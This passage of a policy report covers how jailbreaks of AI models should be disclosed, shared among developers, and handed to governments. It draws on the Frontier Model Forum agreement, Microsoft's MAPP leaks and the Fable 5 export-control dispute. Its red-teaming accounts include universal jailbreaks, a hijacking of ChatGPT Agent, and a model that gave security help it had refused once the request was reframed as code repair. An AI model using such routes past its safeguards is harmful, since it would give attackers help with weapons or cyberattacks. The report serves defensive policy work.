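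The company cannot extend the embargo by doing nothing. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC normally publishes a flaw 45 days after it is reported, whether or not a patch exists. The company can ask for another date, and if it disputes the findings, CERT/CC will post the company's statement. CERT/CC defends the deadline because, in its experience, people who find flaws often feel forced to go public to get them repaired when they have no responsible way to publish. Before publishing, CERT/CC shares the flaw with trusted parties who can help with the solution, and sometimes with operators of critical infrastructure that it believes to be at risk.

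Other organisations choose different periods. VulnCheck allows 120 days with no extensions, but only seven if attackers are already using the flaw. Anthropic also sets deadlines when its staff or models find flaws in other people's software. If the maintainer does not answer within 15 days, Anthropic aims to take the matter to an outside coordinator. A participant in Anthropic's weapons-related bounty, however, would need the company's consent to take a jailbreak to an outside coordinator.

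### Does a deadline suit a jailbreak?

A deadline for disclosing a software flaw puts pressure on the company and lets users protect themselves, for example by switching off the faulty feature. A deadline would also put pressure on an AI developer, but it mostly would not help people protect themselves, because those whom a chemical weapon might kill are generally not the chatbot's customers and have no feature to switch off.

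CERT/CC shortens its embargo for especially serious threats and lengthens it when the repair requires hard changes, such as a new technical standard. A universal jailbreak that gives biological weapons advice and has no known fix meets both conditions, so one exception would shorten the embargo and the other would lengthen it.

The effect of a fixed deadline depends heavily on the weaknesses that take longest to repair. The hypothetical developer from earlier receives 12 severe jailbreaks a month, fixes nine in 60 days and leaves three working for a year. The table shows how long each month's batch would be both public and usable if researchers published the full prompts when the embargo ended.

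| Embargo | Nine routine jailbreaks | Three stubborn ones | Total, in record-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 days | 9 × 15 = 135 | 3 × 320 = 960 | 1,095 |
| 60 days | 0 | 3 × 305 = 915 | 915 |
| 120 days | 0 | 3 × 245 = 735 | 735 |

These figures leave out the possibility that a firm deadline might make the developer work faster. Still, even the longest embargo leaves two-thirds of the exposure in place, so what researchers release matters more than whether they wait 45 or 120 days.

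At the deadline, the researcher could always disclose which model has the weakness, how severe it is, when she reported it and whether it still works. This keeps pressure on the developer and reveals little to attackers, since such weaknesses are common. She would describe the general technique only after the fix had held up against variations. She would keep the prompt secret for as long as people use the model or a successor that might share the weakness, and she would never publish the harmful answer.

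Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (August 2026) contains parts of this scheme. Transluce generally publishes within 60 days, unless both sides agree to an extension and the developer is making a real effort. It may also warn other developers whose models could share the flaw. It withholds details that would mainly help malicious people, especially where nobody can patch the system, as with open-weight models.

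The policy is less clear about jailbreaks that are hard to fix. Transluce lists universal jailbreaks among the flaws that the 60-day limit covers, but it defines those flaws as ones with a specific and feasible technical fix. A universal jailbreak without such a fix therefore seems to fall outside the limit, among the problems that Transluce handles case by case. Transluce also accepts that it may have to sign an NDA to get special access to a model, and that the NDA may override the policy.

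Somebody also has to decide whether a fix is impossible or just late. A developer that made this decision alone could extend any embargo indefinitely, while an outside researcher rarely knows enough about the safeguards to judge. An independent body could decide using evidence from both.

### FLARE-AI and the clearinghouse proposal

An early part of such a system already exists. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. The forms had 7 to 53 fields, only three systems accepted anonymous reports, and the team found little sign that developers passed reports on to competitors. Their open-source tool, also called FLARE-AI, needs as few as six answers. It turns them into a standard file and suggests which developers, coordinators and public databases should receive it.

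In July, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released their tool for reporting AI flaws, described in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026), as a demonstration that delivers reports to only a few organisations. It also connects to CERT/CC, whose specialists review reports and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*.

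Longpre, Zhu and colleagues designed FLARE-AI not to keep the reports, partly because a central collection of unpatched flaws would attract attackers. But each organisation that receives a report holds a copy, and Zhu and colleagues say a researcher might reasonably want to notify a dozen organisations. If each independently has a 99% chance of keeping the report safe, the chance that all of them do is 0.99¹², or about 89%.

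The tool already makes an exception for reports that involve child sexual abuse images. Users answer a question about this at the start, and if they say yes, the tool directs them to the proper authorities without accepting the material. It could treat weapons-related jailbreaks similarly, sending out only a notice that one exists and letting each affected developer collect the prompt through a protected channel.

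Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a permanent clearinghouse that would check who is submitting a jailbreak, grade the finding with help from outside specialists, and tell every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help the researchers publish, pay them a reward funded by the developers, and release figures on how long repairs take. It might also host shared collections of attacks for training classifiers.

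This would deal with most of their complaints, but it would also put every participating company's live records in one place. Someone who broke in could attack all of those companies' models, and the developers would all have to make emergency repairs at the same time. The shared training collections would add to the damage, since they might contain thousands of variations on the original attacks.

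Researchers' findings already sit on their laptops, in email inboxes and on bounty platforms. An employee of one such platform misused the reports he handled. A well-guarded clearinghouse could be safer if it replaces some of these copies instead of adding another.

A coordinating body would hold fewer live records if it deleted each prompt sooner. If it received ten prompts a month and kept each for the two months a repair takes, it would hold about 20 at any time. If it graded and delivered each prompt within a week, then deleted its own copy, it would hold two or three. It would need only the severity, the affected models and the dates to enforce an embargo and publish statistics.

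Deleting a prompt early would make later disputes harder to settle, because the clearinghouse would have to ask the developer or the researcher for it again. The clearinghouse could keep a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the text, to check that nobody had altered the prompt. The training collections are harder to shrink because they are useful only if somebody keeps them. They would be better stored elsewhere.

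Other groups are planning collections of their own. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) describes an industry plan for a confidential channel for reporting AI security incidents and misbehaving agents. A bill before the House Science Committee (2026) would have a US standards agency support voluntary reporting and tracking of AI flaws. If each of these bodies accepted full reports, one jailbreak could be held in several central collections as well as the developers' own. It would be safer if a single body handled the prompts and the others received only case numbers and severity ratings.

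## Should developers share weakness records with their rivals?

A jailbreak that works on one developer's model may also work on its competitors' models. Since March 2025, six large American companies have had an agreement for exchanging records of such weaknesses. Sharing gets more models repaired but also creates more places from which each record could leak. Microsoft has faced the same problem when warning security firms about flaws in its products. Developers should usually share what they find, although the recipient often doesn't need the working prompt.

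### How often a technique works elsewhere

FAR.AI's tests showed that many attacks universal on Grok 4.5 were also universal on Gemini 3.1 Pro. *SoK* (2026), a survey of published jailbreak methods, compares how often prompts built for one model also work on another. The most transferable method succeeded about 43% of the time on average, and several methods did better on the second model than on the one their prompts were built for. A weakness that a developer records as minor, because its own model mostly resists the technique, can therefore be serious in a rival's model.

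Attacks can also transfer between models of very different sizes. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) describes a prompt built for a model with 70 billion parameters that also drew an unsafe answer from one with 125 million. The paper tries to use this transfer as a defence, with small models spotting a jailbreak before the main model answers it. Closed models seem to be harder targets. In *JailBound* (2026), attacks developed on an open-weight model succeeded only 21% of the time on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps because of extra filtering around the hosted model.

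All these figures describe methods from research papers. The rate that matters most here is how often a jailbreak in one leading developer's files works on another's current model, and no one has published it. Whatever that rate is, sharing would probably benefit some developers more than others. *SoK* warns that once attackers can practise on advanced models, models with weaker safeguards are in more danger. If so, a company with strong safeguards can expect to give more useful records than it receives.

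### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement to share information about dangers specific to the most advanced AI. The Forum announced the agreement on 28 March 2025. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum's staff had spent the previous year settling the scope and legal protections with the members' experts and lawyers. They had also arranged some smaller exchanges, such as helping to notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks.

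The agreement covers three categories of information, and two of them overlap with weakness records.

| Category | The Forum's examples | Corresponding weakness records |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks, tampering with training data, other ways past safeguards | Jailbreaks |
| Threats | Likely attackers, their methods, technical signs of an attack | Few or none |
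| Capabilities of concern | Abilities related to weapons, cyberattacks or a model acting by itself | Results of dangerous-capability evaluations, and possibly elicitation methods |

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, an issue brief from May 2026, lists the only nine purposes for which recipients may use what they receive: threat detection, safe model development, incident response, model evaluations, safeguards, safety research, internal safety guidance, monitoring, and finding weaknesses in their own systems. Most entries repeat that the use must serve safety or security. Safe model development includes generating artificial training examples, so a recipient may turn one shared jailbreak into a training set, which it must then protect too.

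In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had used the agreement to exchange security vulnerabilities, improved safety procedures and "jailbreak repositories", which suggests that they share whole collections as well as single findings. They had also used the agreement to develop test datasets and guidance on dual-use prompts, which can have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. The Forum says that its legal and technical systems keep the exchange confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. It does not explain how these systems work, so outsiders can't tell whether members send files directly to one another or place them in a common store.

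The Forum calls the first year's results "promising" and credits the exchange with concrete improvements at member firms. It has not published how many records members shared, how many of the recipients' models had the same weakness, or how long the repairs took. Without such figures, outsiders can't judge whether the agreement prevents much harm. Aggregate figures would give an attacker almost nothing, so security is a weak reason for withholding them. The Forum also hasn't said what happens to a member that leaks a record or uses one for a forbidden purpose.

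Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) points out that SpaceXAI does not belong to the Forum, and neither does any start-up or smaller company. SpaceXAI makes Grok 4.5, the easiest to break of the four models in FAR.AI's comparison, so it would probably gain most from its rivals' warnings, but it does not get them through the Forum. The Forum plans a trial with developers outside its membership, starting with other leading AI companies, and is exploring what it could share with governments. Admitting a company with weak safeguards would help most, but such a company may be careless about storing the jailbreaks it receives. The Forum could reasonably ask newcomers to meet a storage standard, such as one of RAND's security levels, before they receive working prompts.

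### Microsoft's early warnings and the SharePoint attacks

Microsoft has been sharing records of unpatched flaws for much longer. Through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), it tells selected security firms about flaws in its products, usually two weeks before it releases the patches. The firms sign non-disclosure agreements and use the warning to prepare protections for their own customers.

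At a hacking contest in May 2025, a researcher demonstrated a way to break into SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. Microsoft notified the MAPP firms on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, the security company Trend Micro's flaw-hunting group (cited in Outlook Business, *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*). Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) dates the first attempted attacks to 7 July as well, one day before Microsoft released the patch. The patch was incomplete, and Microsoft did not finish the repair until 21 July. By then mass attacks had begun, and intruders took over more than 400 servers (Paganini, 2025, *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*).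 Microsoft blamed two Chinese state groups and a third group, probably also based in China, that used the flaws to spread ransomware.

Childs concluded that "a leak happened here somewhere", because the attackers' method worked before the patch came out and got around it afterwards. Microsoft investigated whether MAPP was the source, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing Whether Cyber Alert Tipped Off Chinese Hackers* (2025). But Slashdot's *Did a Vendor's Leak Help Attackers Exploit Microsoft's SharePoint Servers?* quotes another specialist, Satnam Narang, on a researcher who had reproduced the attack with help from Google's Gemini model. The attackers could have done something similar. The contest had also shown, weeks before the first notice, that SharePoint could be broken into. The timing makes a leak plausible, but no direct evidence of one is public.

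Firmer evidence comes from 2012, when Microsoft announced that it had removed a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for breaking its non-disclosure agreement (Wee, *MAPP Update*, 2012). In a later case, Microsoft reportedly only suspected a Chinese participant of helping hackers before the 2021 attacks on its Exchange email software, according to *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD. Those attacks affected tens of thousands of organisations.

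After the SharePoint attacks, Microsoft limited what it sends to firms in countries that require them to report flaws to the government. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reports that the change took effect in July, though Microsoft confirmed it only on 20 August. Paganini writes that these firms now get a general written description instead of code that demonstrates the attack. FDD says the decision appears to confirm that the Chinese government passes MAPP information to its hackers. That goes too far, because Microsoft would have had good reason to take the same precaution even if it only suspected a leak.

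### China's reporting rule

In July 2021, three Chinese government bodies issued the rule behind Microsoft's decision, and it took effect that September, according to *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023). It requires companies to give the authorities details of a flaw within two days. Linklaters' *US China tech between an IT rock and a hard place* explains that the rule applies to makers of network products and operators of networks within China, and that an American company's Chinese subsidiary can face fines for failing to report. The duty was still in force in 2026, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026).

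The Record's *Vulnerability laws create ‘bug bounties with Chinese characteristics’* cites a finding by the Atlantic Council, Cary and Del Rosso's institute, that information about reported flaws reaches state-sponsored hackers. It is less clear that a security firm must report a flaw in another company's product, which is what a MAPP notice describes. However, FDD points to a separate 2017 law that requires all Chinese companies to assist the intelligence services. A firm that intends to honour its agreement with Microsoft could therefore still have to hand over the notice.

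The rule defines network products broadly enough that an online AI model might qualify, although a jailbreak may not count as the kind of flaw it covers. Given this uncertainty, a developer should find out what the law could force the recipient to disclose before sending a record of an unpatched weakness to a foreign company or to a rival with staff in China.

Sharing under the Forum's agreement offers a larger benefit from each recipient than MAPP does, because a member that learns of a weakness in its own model can fix it. MAPP firms can't repair Microsoft's software, only detect or block attacks on it. But Forum members may have to keep the secret for much longer. Microsoft needs secrecy for only two weeks, after which customers can install a patch, whereas a jailbreak that is hard to fix may keep working for a year.

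### A worked example

The following figures are illustrative, since no one has published a leak rate for shared jailbreaks. Suppose a developer sends a working prompt to six other companies, and each has a 2% chance of leaking it before the recipients fix their models. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − 0.98⁶ ≈ 11%

It rises to about 22% with 12 recipients and 45% with 30.

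Now suppose that each of the six recipients has one model and that the technique works on 40% of them, close to the best average rate in *SoK*. On average, 2.4 models are then open to attack. If the developer stays silent, attackers may discover the technique and use it on all of those models. If it shares the prompt, the recipients can repair them, but the prompt may leak to attackers before they do. If the developer has already patched its own model, only the recipients' 2.4 models are at stake, and sharing protects more models than it endangers when attackers have more than an 11% chance of finding the technique without a leak.

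The developer could send a written description instead of the prompt. Suppose only half of the affected companies find and fix the weakness from the description, and a leaked description is a tenth as useful to an attacker as the prompt. If attackers have a 50% chance of finding the technique unaided, sending the prompt protects 2.4 × 0.50 = 1.2 models on average and endangers 2.4 × 0.114 = 0.27, for a net gain of 0.93. The same calculation gives the other entries.

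| Chance that attackers find it unaided | Net models protected by sharing the prompt | By sharing a description |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| 20% | +0.21 | +0.21 |
| 50% | +0.93 | +0.57 |

In this example, a developer should share only a description of an obscure technique, but the full prompt for one that attackers will probably find soon. It should therefore be most reluctant to share the full prompts for discoveries that took specialists months.

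Leak risks at different AI companies are not independent, because the companies share contractors and testing firms. For a given leak rate at each company, this makes at least one leak less likely than if the risks were independent. If all six companies have a 2% chance of a leak and always leak together, the chance of at least one leak is also 2%. Shared repositories are a bigger worry, because one leak would release the whole collection, including records of weaknesses that the recipient's own model never had. Sending each record only to the companies that need it is slower, but a theft would expose far fewer records.

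### What to send instead of the prompt

The developer can find out which companies need a record by trying the prompt on each rival's model. If it works on two of the six, the developer can send the record to those two alone, which cuts the chance of a leak to about 4% and still allows every affected model to be repaired. But testing sends the prompt to the rival's servers, where it may stay in the logs without being marked as sensitive. Testing may also break the rival's terms of use. Forum members could solve both problems by giving one another test accounts that keep no ordinary logs and return only the answers.

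Sharing only a test result is safer than sharing a description of the weakness, but less useful, because the developer learns that its model failed but not what to repair. Gray Swan already publishes results for each model while keeping its test questions private. Attackers can still use published results to choose which model to try first.

Sharing a trained classifier would let the recipient block an attack that its staff have never read. This seems attractive for weapons-related jailbreaks, but someone who stole the classifier could try prompts against it in private until one got through, and the developer would have no account to close. A classifier may also work poorly with another company's model or block requests that the other company allows. Defenders can train a good classifier from very few examples, so the recipient might do better to build its own from a single prompt and then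 delete the prompt.

Developers can also share defences without sharing records of the attacks they stop. Alongside the results described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI published a minimum standard for safeguards, made up entirely of defences that leading developers already use. Adopting these would probably help a weaker company more than receiving individual warnings, because a model whose safeguards can be broken for $58 has too many weaknesses to fix one at a time. Sharing individual records is more useful between companies whose safeguards are already strong.

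### Competition law

Agreements between competitors can draw scrutiny under American antitrust law, and Lawfare notes that the prospect of official action can deter a cautious company. Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, told Congress in June that the Forum's members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). He was talking about distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a rival's model. The members had already exchanged jailbreaks by then, so their lawyers evidently do not think the law forbids such exchanges.

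The more likely effect is delay. Just Security reports that in-house lawyers cannot simply authorise researchers to contact their counterparts at other companies, because each case may need its own legal review. For a jailbreak that works today, a few weeks of review could remove much of the benefit of sharing it. Legal uncertainty grew in late 2024, when the US government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In his written testimony, *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) asked for clear guidance on competition law and export controls.

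Software companies also once worried that sharing information about cyber threats could violate competition law. In 2014 two government agencies declared that competition law should not prevent legitimate sharing of this kind, but their statement could not protect a company from private lawsuits or state law. Congress passed an explicit exemption in 2015. According to Just Security, that exemption does not cover the new risks from AI.

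The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a bill two U.S. senators introduced in July 2026, would create a similar exemption for AI. Companies could exchange information about certain severe risks, including help with chemical, biological or cyber weapons, if they did so in good faith and only for security. A recipient would need internal controls to limit other uses of the information, and a company that relied on the exemption in court would have to prove that it qualified. A Just Security article supports the bill, but it is not neutral because its writers advised the sponsors on the bill.

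The bill would cover the most dangerous jailbreaks but seems to leave out many others, such as one that makes a model write fraudulent emails. Companies would still need a lawyer to decide whether the bill covers a particular finding. Agreeing on a list of eligible categories in advance would take less time than reviewing each record. The Forum's three categories already provide part of such a list.

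### Using a rival's weakness against it

Sharing records might lead rivals to cooperate too much, which is the legal worry, but rivals may also use the records against each other. A salesperson could tell a customer about a jailbreak that works on a competitor's model, and a lobbyist could tell an official. Forum members examine one another's models, as Amazon's report on Anthropic's Fable 5 shows. None of the Forum's nine permitted uses covers marketing, but a company might find it hard to prove that a rival's salesperson learned of a weakness from the shared records.

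Fear that rivals will use the information against them probably discourages developers from sharing weaknesses they have not yet fixed. Waiting for a repair also reduces the damage from a leak, so the delay is reasonable for routine jailbreaks. But if a weakness has no known fix, waiting could leave every other company unwarned for a year. The developer could instead send a general description at once, through an intermediary that removes its name, and share the prompt that triggers the weakness after fixing its own model or after an agreed deadline. Removing the name gives only partial protection, because a recipient can try the technique on each competitor's model to see which ones are vulnerable.

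Elicitation methods create a stronger temptation, because a method that improves a model's performance on a dangerous test may also improve it on ordinary paid work. An engineer who has read about the method can't forget it when she returns to her usual project. Developers should therefore share the results of capability tests much more freely than the setups that produced them. A rival needs to know that models of a certain strength can now carry out a certain kind of attack, and it can usually test its own model with its own tools.

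Sharing also lets a company spend less on its own testing and rely on its competitors' work. The Forum could ask members to contribute records in proportion to their size, but a company could meet its quota with trivial findings. Some free-riding seems worth accepting, because withholding records from a company that contributes little could leave its model more likely to give someone instructions for a weapon, which would harm people outside the company.

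### Handling labels

Recipients also need to know who they may share a record with. Computer-security teams often indicate this with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of such teams. The Forum does not mention labels in its public descriptions of its agreement, but the protocol would suit weakness records fairly well.

| Label | Who may receive the information | Part of a weakness record it could suit |
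|---|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals to whom the sender gives it | The working prompt |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | A description of the technique |
| Amber | The same people, and clients who need it | A warning to businesses that have built products on the model |
| Green | The recipient's wider professional community | General advice on defences |
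| Clear | Anyone | Severity, and the dates of report and repair |

The difference between the two amber labels matters because a security firm may have a few hundred clients to warn, while an AI developer may have millions, including the people who would misuse the technique. The sender has no reason to share the harmful answer itself, so it should not be sent under any label.

Labels take almost no effort to use, and they prevent people from mistakenly forwarding a file to a colleague who doesn't need it. They would not have stopped Hangzhou DPTech, which broke a signed contract. Labels cover only who may see a record, so the Forum would still need its list of permitted uses. They also don't override a recipient's legal duty to report, so the sender still has to check which laws apply to each recipient.

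## When should governments be told, and can they keep the records safe?

Governments already receive some of the most sensitive records of model weaknesses, mostly because developers choose to send them. Government specialists find weaknesses that a company's own staff miss, and officials can warn hospitals or banks about a threat. But records can also leak from a government office, and an intelligence agency may want to exploit the weakness. A government can also take a model off the market, as the US government did with two Anthropic models in June 2026, about a day after it heard of a jailbreak.

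### What the testing institutes receive

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and its British counterpart AISI both test models under voluntary agreements. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), AISI began searching in May 2025 for universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of those safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, its internal rules on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations. It also switched off account bans and some other defences so that AISI could test one part of the system at a time.

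AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to each by changing the product, changing how it enforced its rules, or retraining classifiers. Towards the end, AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many warnings, so a real attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing.

CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and found two flaws that it first thought no attacker could use. It then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have used it to control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

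Anthropic gave the institutes even more. According to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institutes received models with every level of protection from none to full, details of how the safeguards fit together, live classifier scores, lists of specific prohibited requests, and documentation of weaknesses that Anthropic already knew about. The testers found several ways past the classifiers. Anthropic patched some of them, but it redesigned the system in response to one universal jailbreak because a patch would not have stopped similar attacks.

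Both accounts come from the companies, which chose the examples and gave no count of findings that remained unfixed. They still make a good case for deep access, because weaknesses of this kind are hard to find from outside. Anthropic says its documents let the testers aim at likely weak points instead of "searching blindly". The same documents would also help a thief target those points. Between them, the two institutes have received almost every kind of weakness record, from more than one company.

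As with outside researchers, a developer can reduce this risk by having the testers work on the developer's systems, but the testers would still need somewhere to keep their findings.

Developers can also withdraw access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic did not let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release in September. The report gave no reason, and neither side said the partnership had ended. AISI could still examine the model after release, but customers would already be using it.

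### The Fable 5 case

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It shares an underlying model with Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times and that officials had not objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

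That week, researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials on another subject. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. He did that day, adding that other companies' models worried him too.

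Other accounts make this look less accidental. In *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model*, Nolan (2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on Fable 5. Axios reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

The two sides disagree about what happened on 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, placing both models under export controls. Anthropic now needed permission to provide them to any foreign national, even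 one living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, says that the letter did not specify the danger and that officials had given only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. Anthropic had reviewed a report that it "believe[d]" was the basis for the order. So Anthropic seems to have had Amazon's findings but no confirmation that the government was relying on them, or on them alone.

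On 13 June, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks said that Amodei refused and that the administration issued the order "reluctantly". He rejected the argument that the jailbreak was minor, saying that only the safeguards separated the public from what he called a cyberweapon. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the administration would not have issued the order if Anthropic had started on a fix or paused access.

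These accounts are partly compatible. Officials may have thought a few hours was ample time to pause a model, and Anthropic may have seen no reason to pause it. But the offer to fix the problem meant little if the deadline was 90 minutes, because the repair took more than two weeks.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China, but retellings differ on whether they suspected it of using this jailbreak or of gaining access to Mythos. Nobody has published evidence for either version, and Anthropic says officials did not raise Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. By then, Anthropic had widened access to Mythos, including to a South Korean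 company that officials suspected of ties to China.

Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the security specialist who criticised NDAs for bug hunters. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused an explicit request for a security review but did ordinary repair work on the same code. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into test scripts. Moussouris regards this as routine defence, not a jailbreak, and wrote that nobody could meaningfully fix it without making the model worse for defenders.

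Kahn (2026), in *'Fix this code'*, notes that an attacker could use the same process, because a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. How dangerous the finding was also depends on how much help attackers could get elsewhere. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter arguing that several other models could provide the same help. Moussouris acknowledges that her colleagues had not read Amazon's report when they signed, so their letter is better evidence about AI tools in general than about this finding.

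Anthropic later tested the same tasks on other models and found that many weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the flaws described in the report. It tried the exploit demonstration on eight models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce it. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new and would belong at or near the bottom of Anthropic's severity scale. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, but anyone with the report could repeat the comparison.

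Anthropic nevertheless trained a classifier to block the technique. Blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same flaws, so the classifier probably did little to keep this help from attackers. It may have made it harder to get through requests that are more dangerous, because it also blocks requests close to them. But it also interrupted legitimate coding more often, as Moussouris had warned.

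The government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. According to Anthropic, CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

### What an agreed procedure would have changed

If the government had sent Anthropic the report it was relying on, the two sides could at least have argued about the same evidence. They could have settled much of the dispute over the main technical question in a day or two by having CAISI give the same code to several weaker models and compare the answers.

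An agreed procedure could also have named the reviewers in advance. Anthropic picked Moussouris itself, and Kahn cites an Axios source who said the choice worsened relations with the White House, where an official considered her a "radical Democrat". Whether or not that complaint was fair, a reviewer whom only one side trusts cannot resolve a dispute. A panel that both sides had chosen before any jailbreak came up would have been harder to dismiss.

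Anthropic could also have restricted Fable 5 without shutting it down, for example by sending all security-related coding requests to an older model for three days while CAISI ran its comparison. Users would have lost one function instead of the whole model. A more serious jailbreak might require a full pause before anyone had graded it, so the procedure would need an emergency rule. If that pause ended automatically after a few days unless the reviewers confirmed the danger, the government could act quickly without making a hasty decision permanent.

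Such a procedure would have done much less to reduce mistrust. If officials were mainly worried about China, or had wanted export controls all along, a low severity score might not have changed their minds. The procedure also could not have given the government legal authority it lacked. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because the export powers it used were never designed for AI systems that the public uses over the internet.

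The case may discourage companies from talking to the government. Ma (2026) reports in *'It's not a jailbreak'* that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, predicted that developers might become less willing to discuss possible weaknesses. Companies do have a reason to stay silent, but silence would not have protected Anthropic, because Amazon made the report. A developer that tells officials early can include its test results and repair plan. If it waits, officials may hear about the jailbreak from an investor or competitor who has neither.

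### Anthropic's promise and the software clearinghouse

When the controls ended, Anthropic promised to notify "appropriate government counterparts" of significant jailbreaks and to share the resulting safeguards for independent testing. It did not set a deadline, name a single recipient or define "significant", though its draft severity scale could supply a threshold. Anthropic says it had been working with the Treasury, the Commerce Department, two White House offices and several national security agencies. Sending a jailbreak prompt to all of them would show it to far more people than are needed to fix the weakness.

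Anthropic also agreed to join a new government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. President Trump had ordered its creation on 2 June in the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The clearinghouse is to coordinate searches for vulnerabilities, confirm the findings and help distribute patches. It does not cover jailbreaks, which are a different kind of weakness that customers cannot fix by installing a patch. If a jailbroken model found a new flaw in a web browser, only the browser flaw would belong in the clearinghouse.

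The White House launched the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, on 14 July. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) explains that it collects reports of flaws found with AI and passes some to VINCE, CERT/CC's online system for coordinated disclosure. Participation is voluntary. Cybersecurity Dive quotes Moussouris as doubting that it can prevent duplicate searches, since researchers outside the scheme will keep scanning whatever they like. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* notes that Gold Eagle's success depends on whether companies trust it with what they find.

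By late July the government had not explained how it would keep submissions confidential. A 2015 law on sharing cyber threats can exempt submissions from public-records requests and protect the sender from some lawsuits, but only if the sender meets its conditions. The law firm K&L Gates warns that a report sent through a university's system might not count as sharing with the federal government. Congress had let the law lapse several times, and the latest extension ran only to 30 September 2026. A company needs to check whether the protection is in force on the day it submits a report, and whether it would still cover that report if the law lapsed again.

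The 2015 law fits jailbreaks poorly. It covers methods of defeating a "security control", which it defines as something that protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system. A jailbreak that draws weapons advice from a chatbot exposes no private data and leaves the system running normally. A developer could argue that the law applies, but relying on that argument to send a prompt that still works would be risky.

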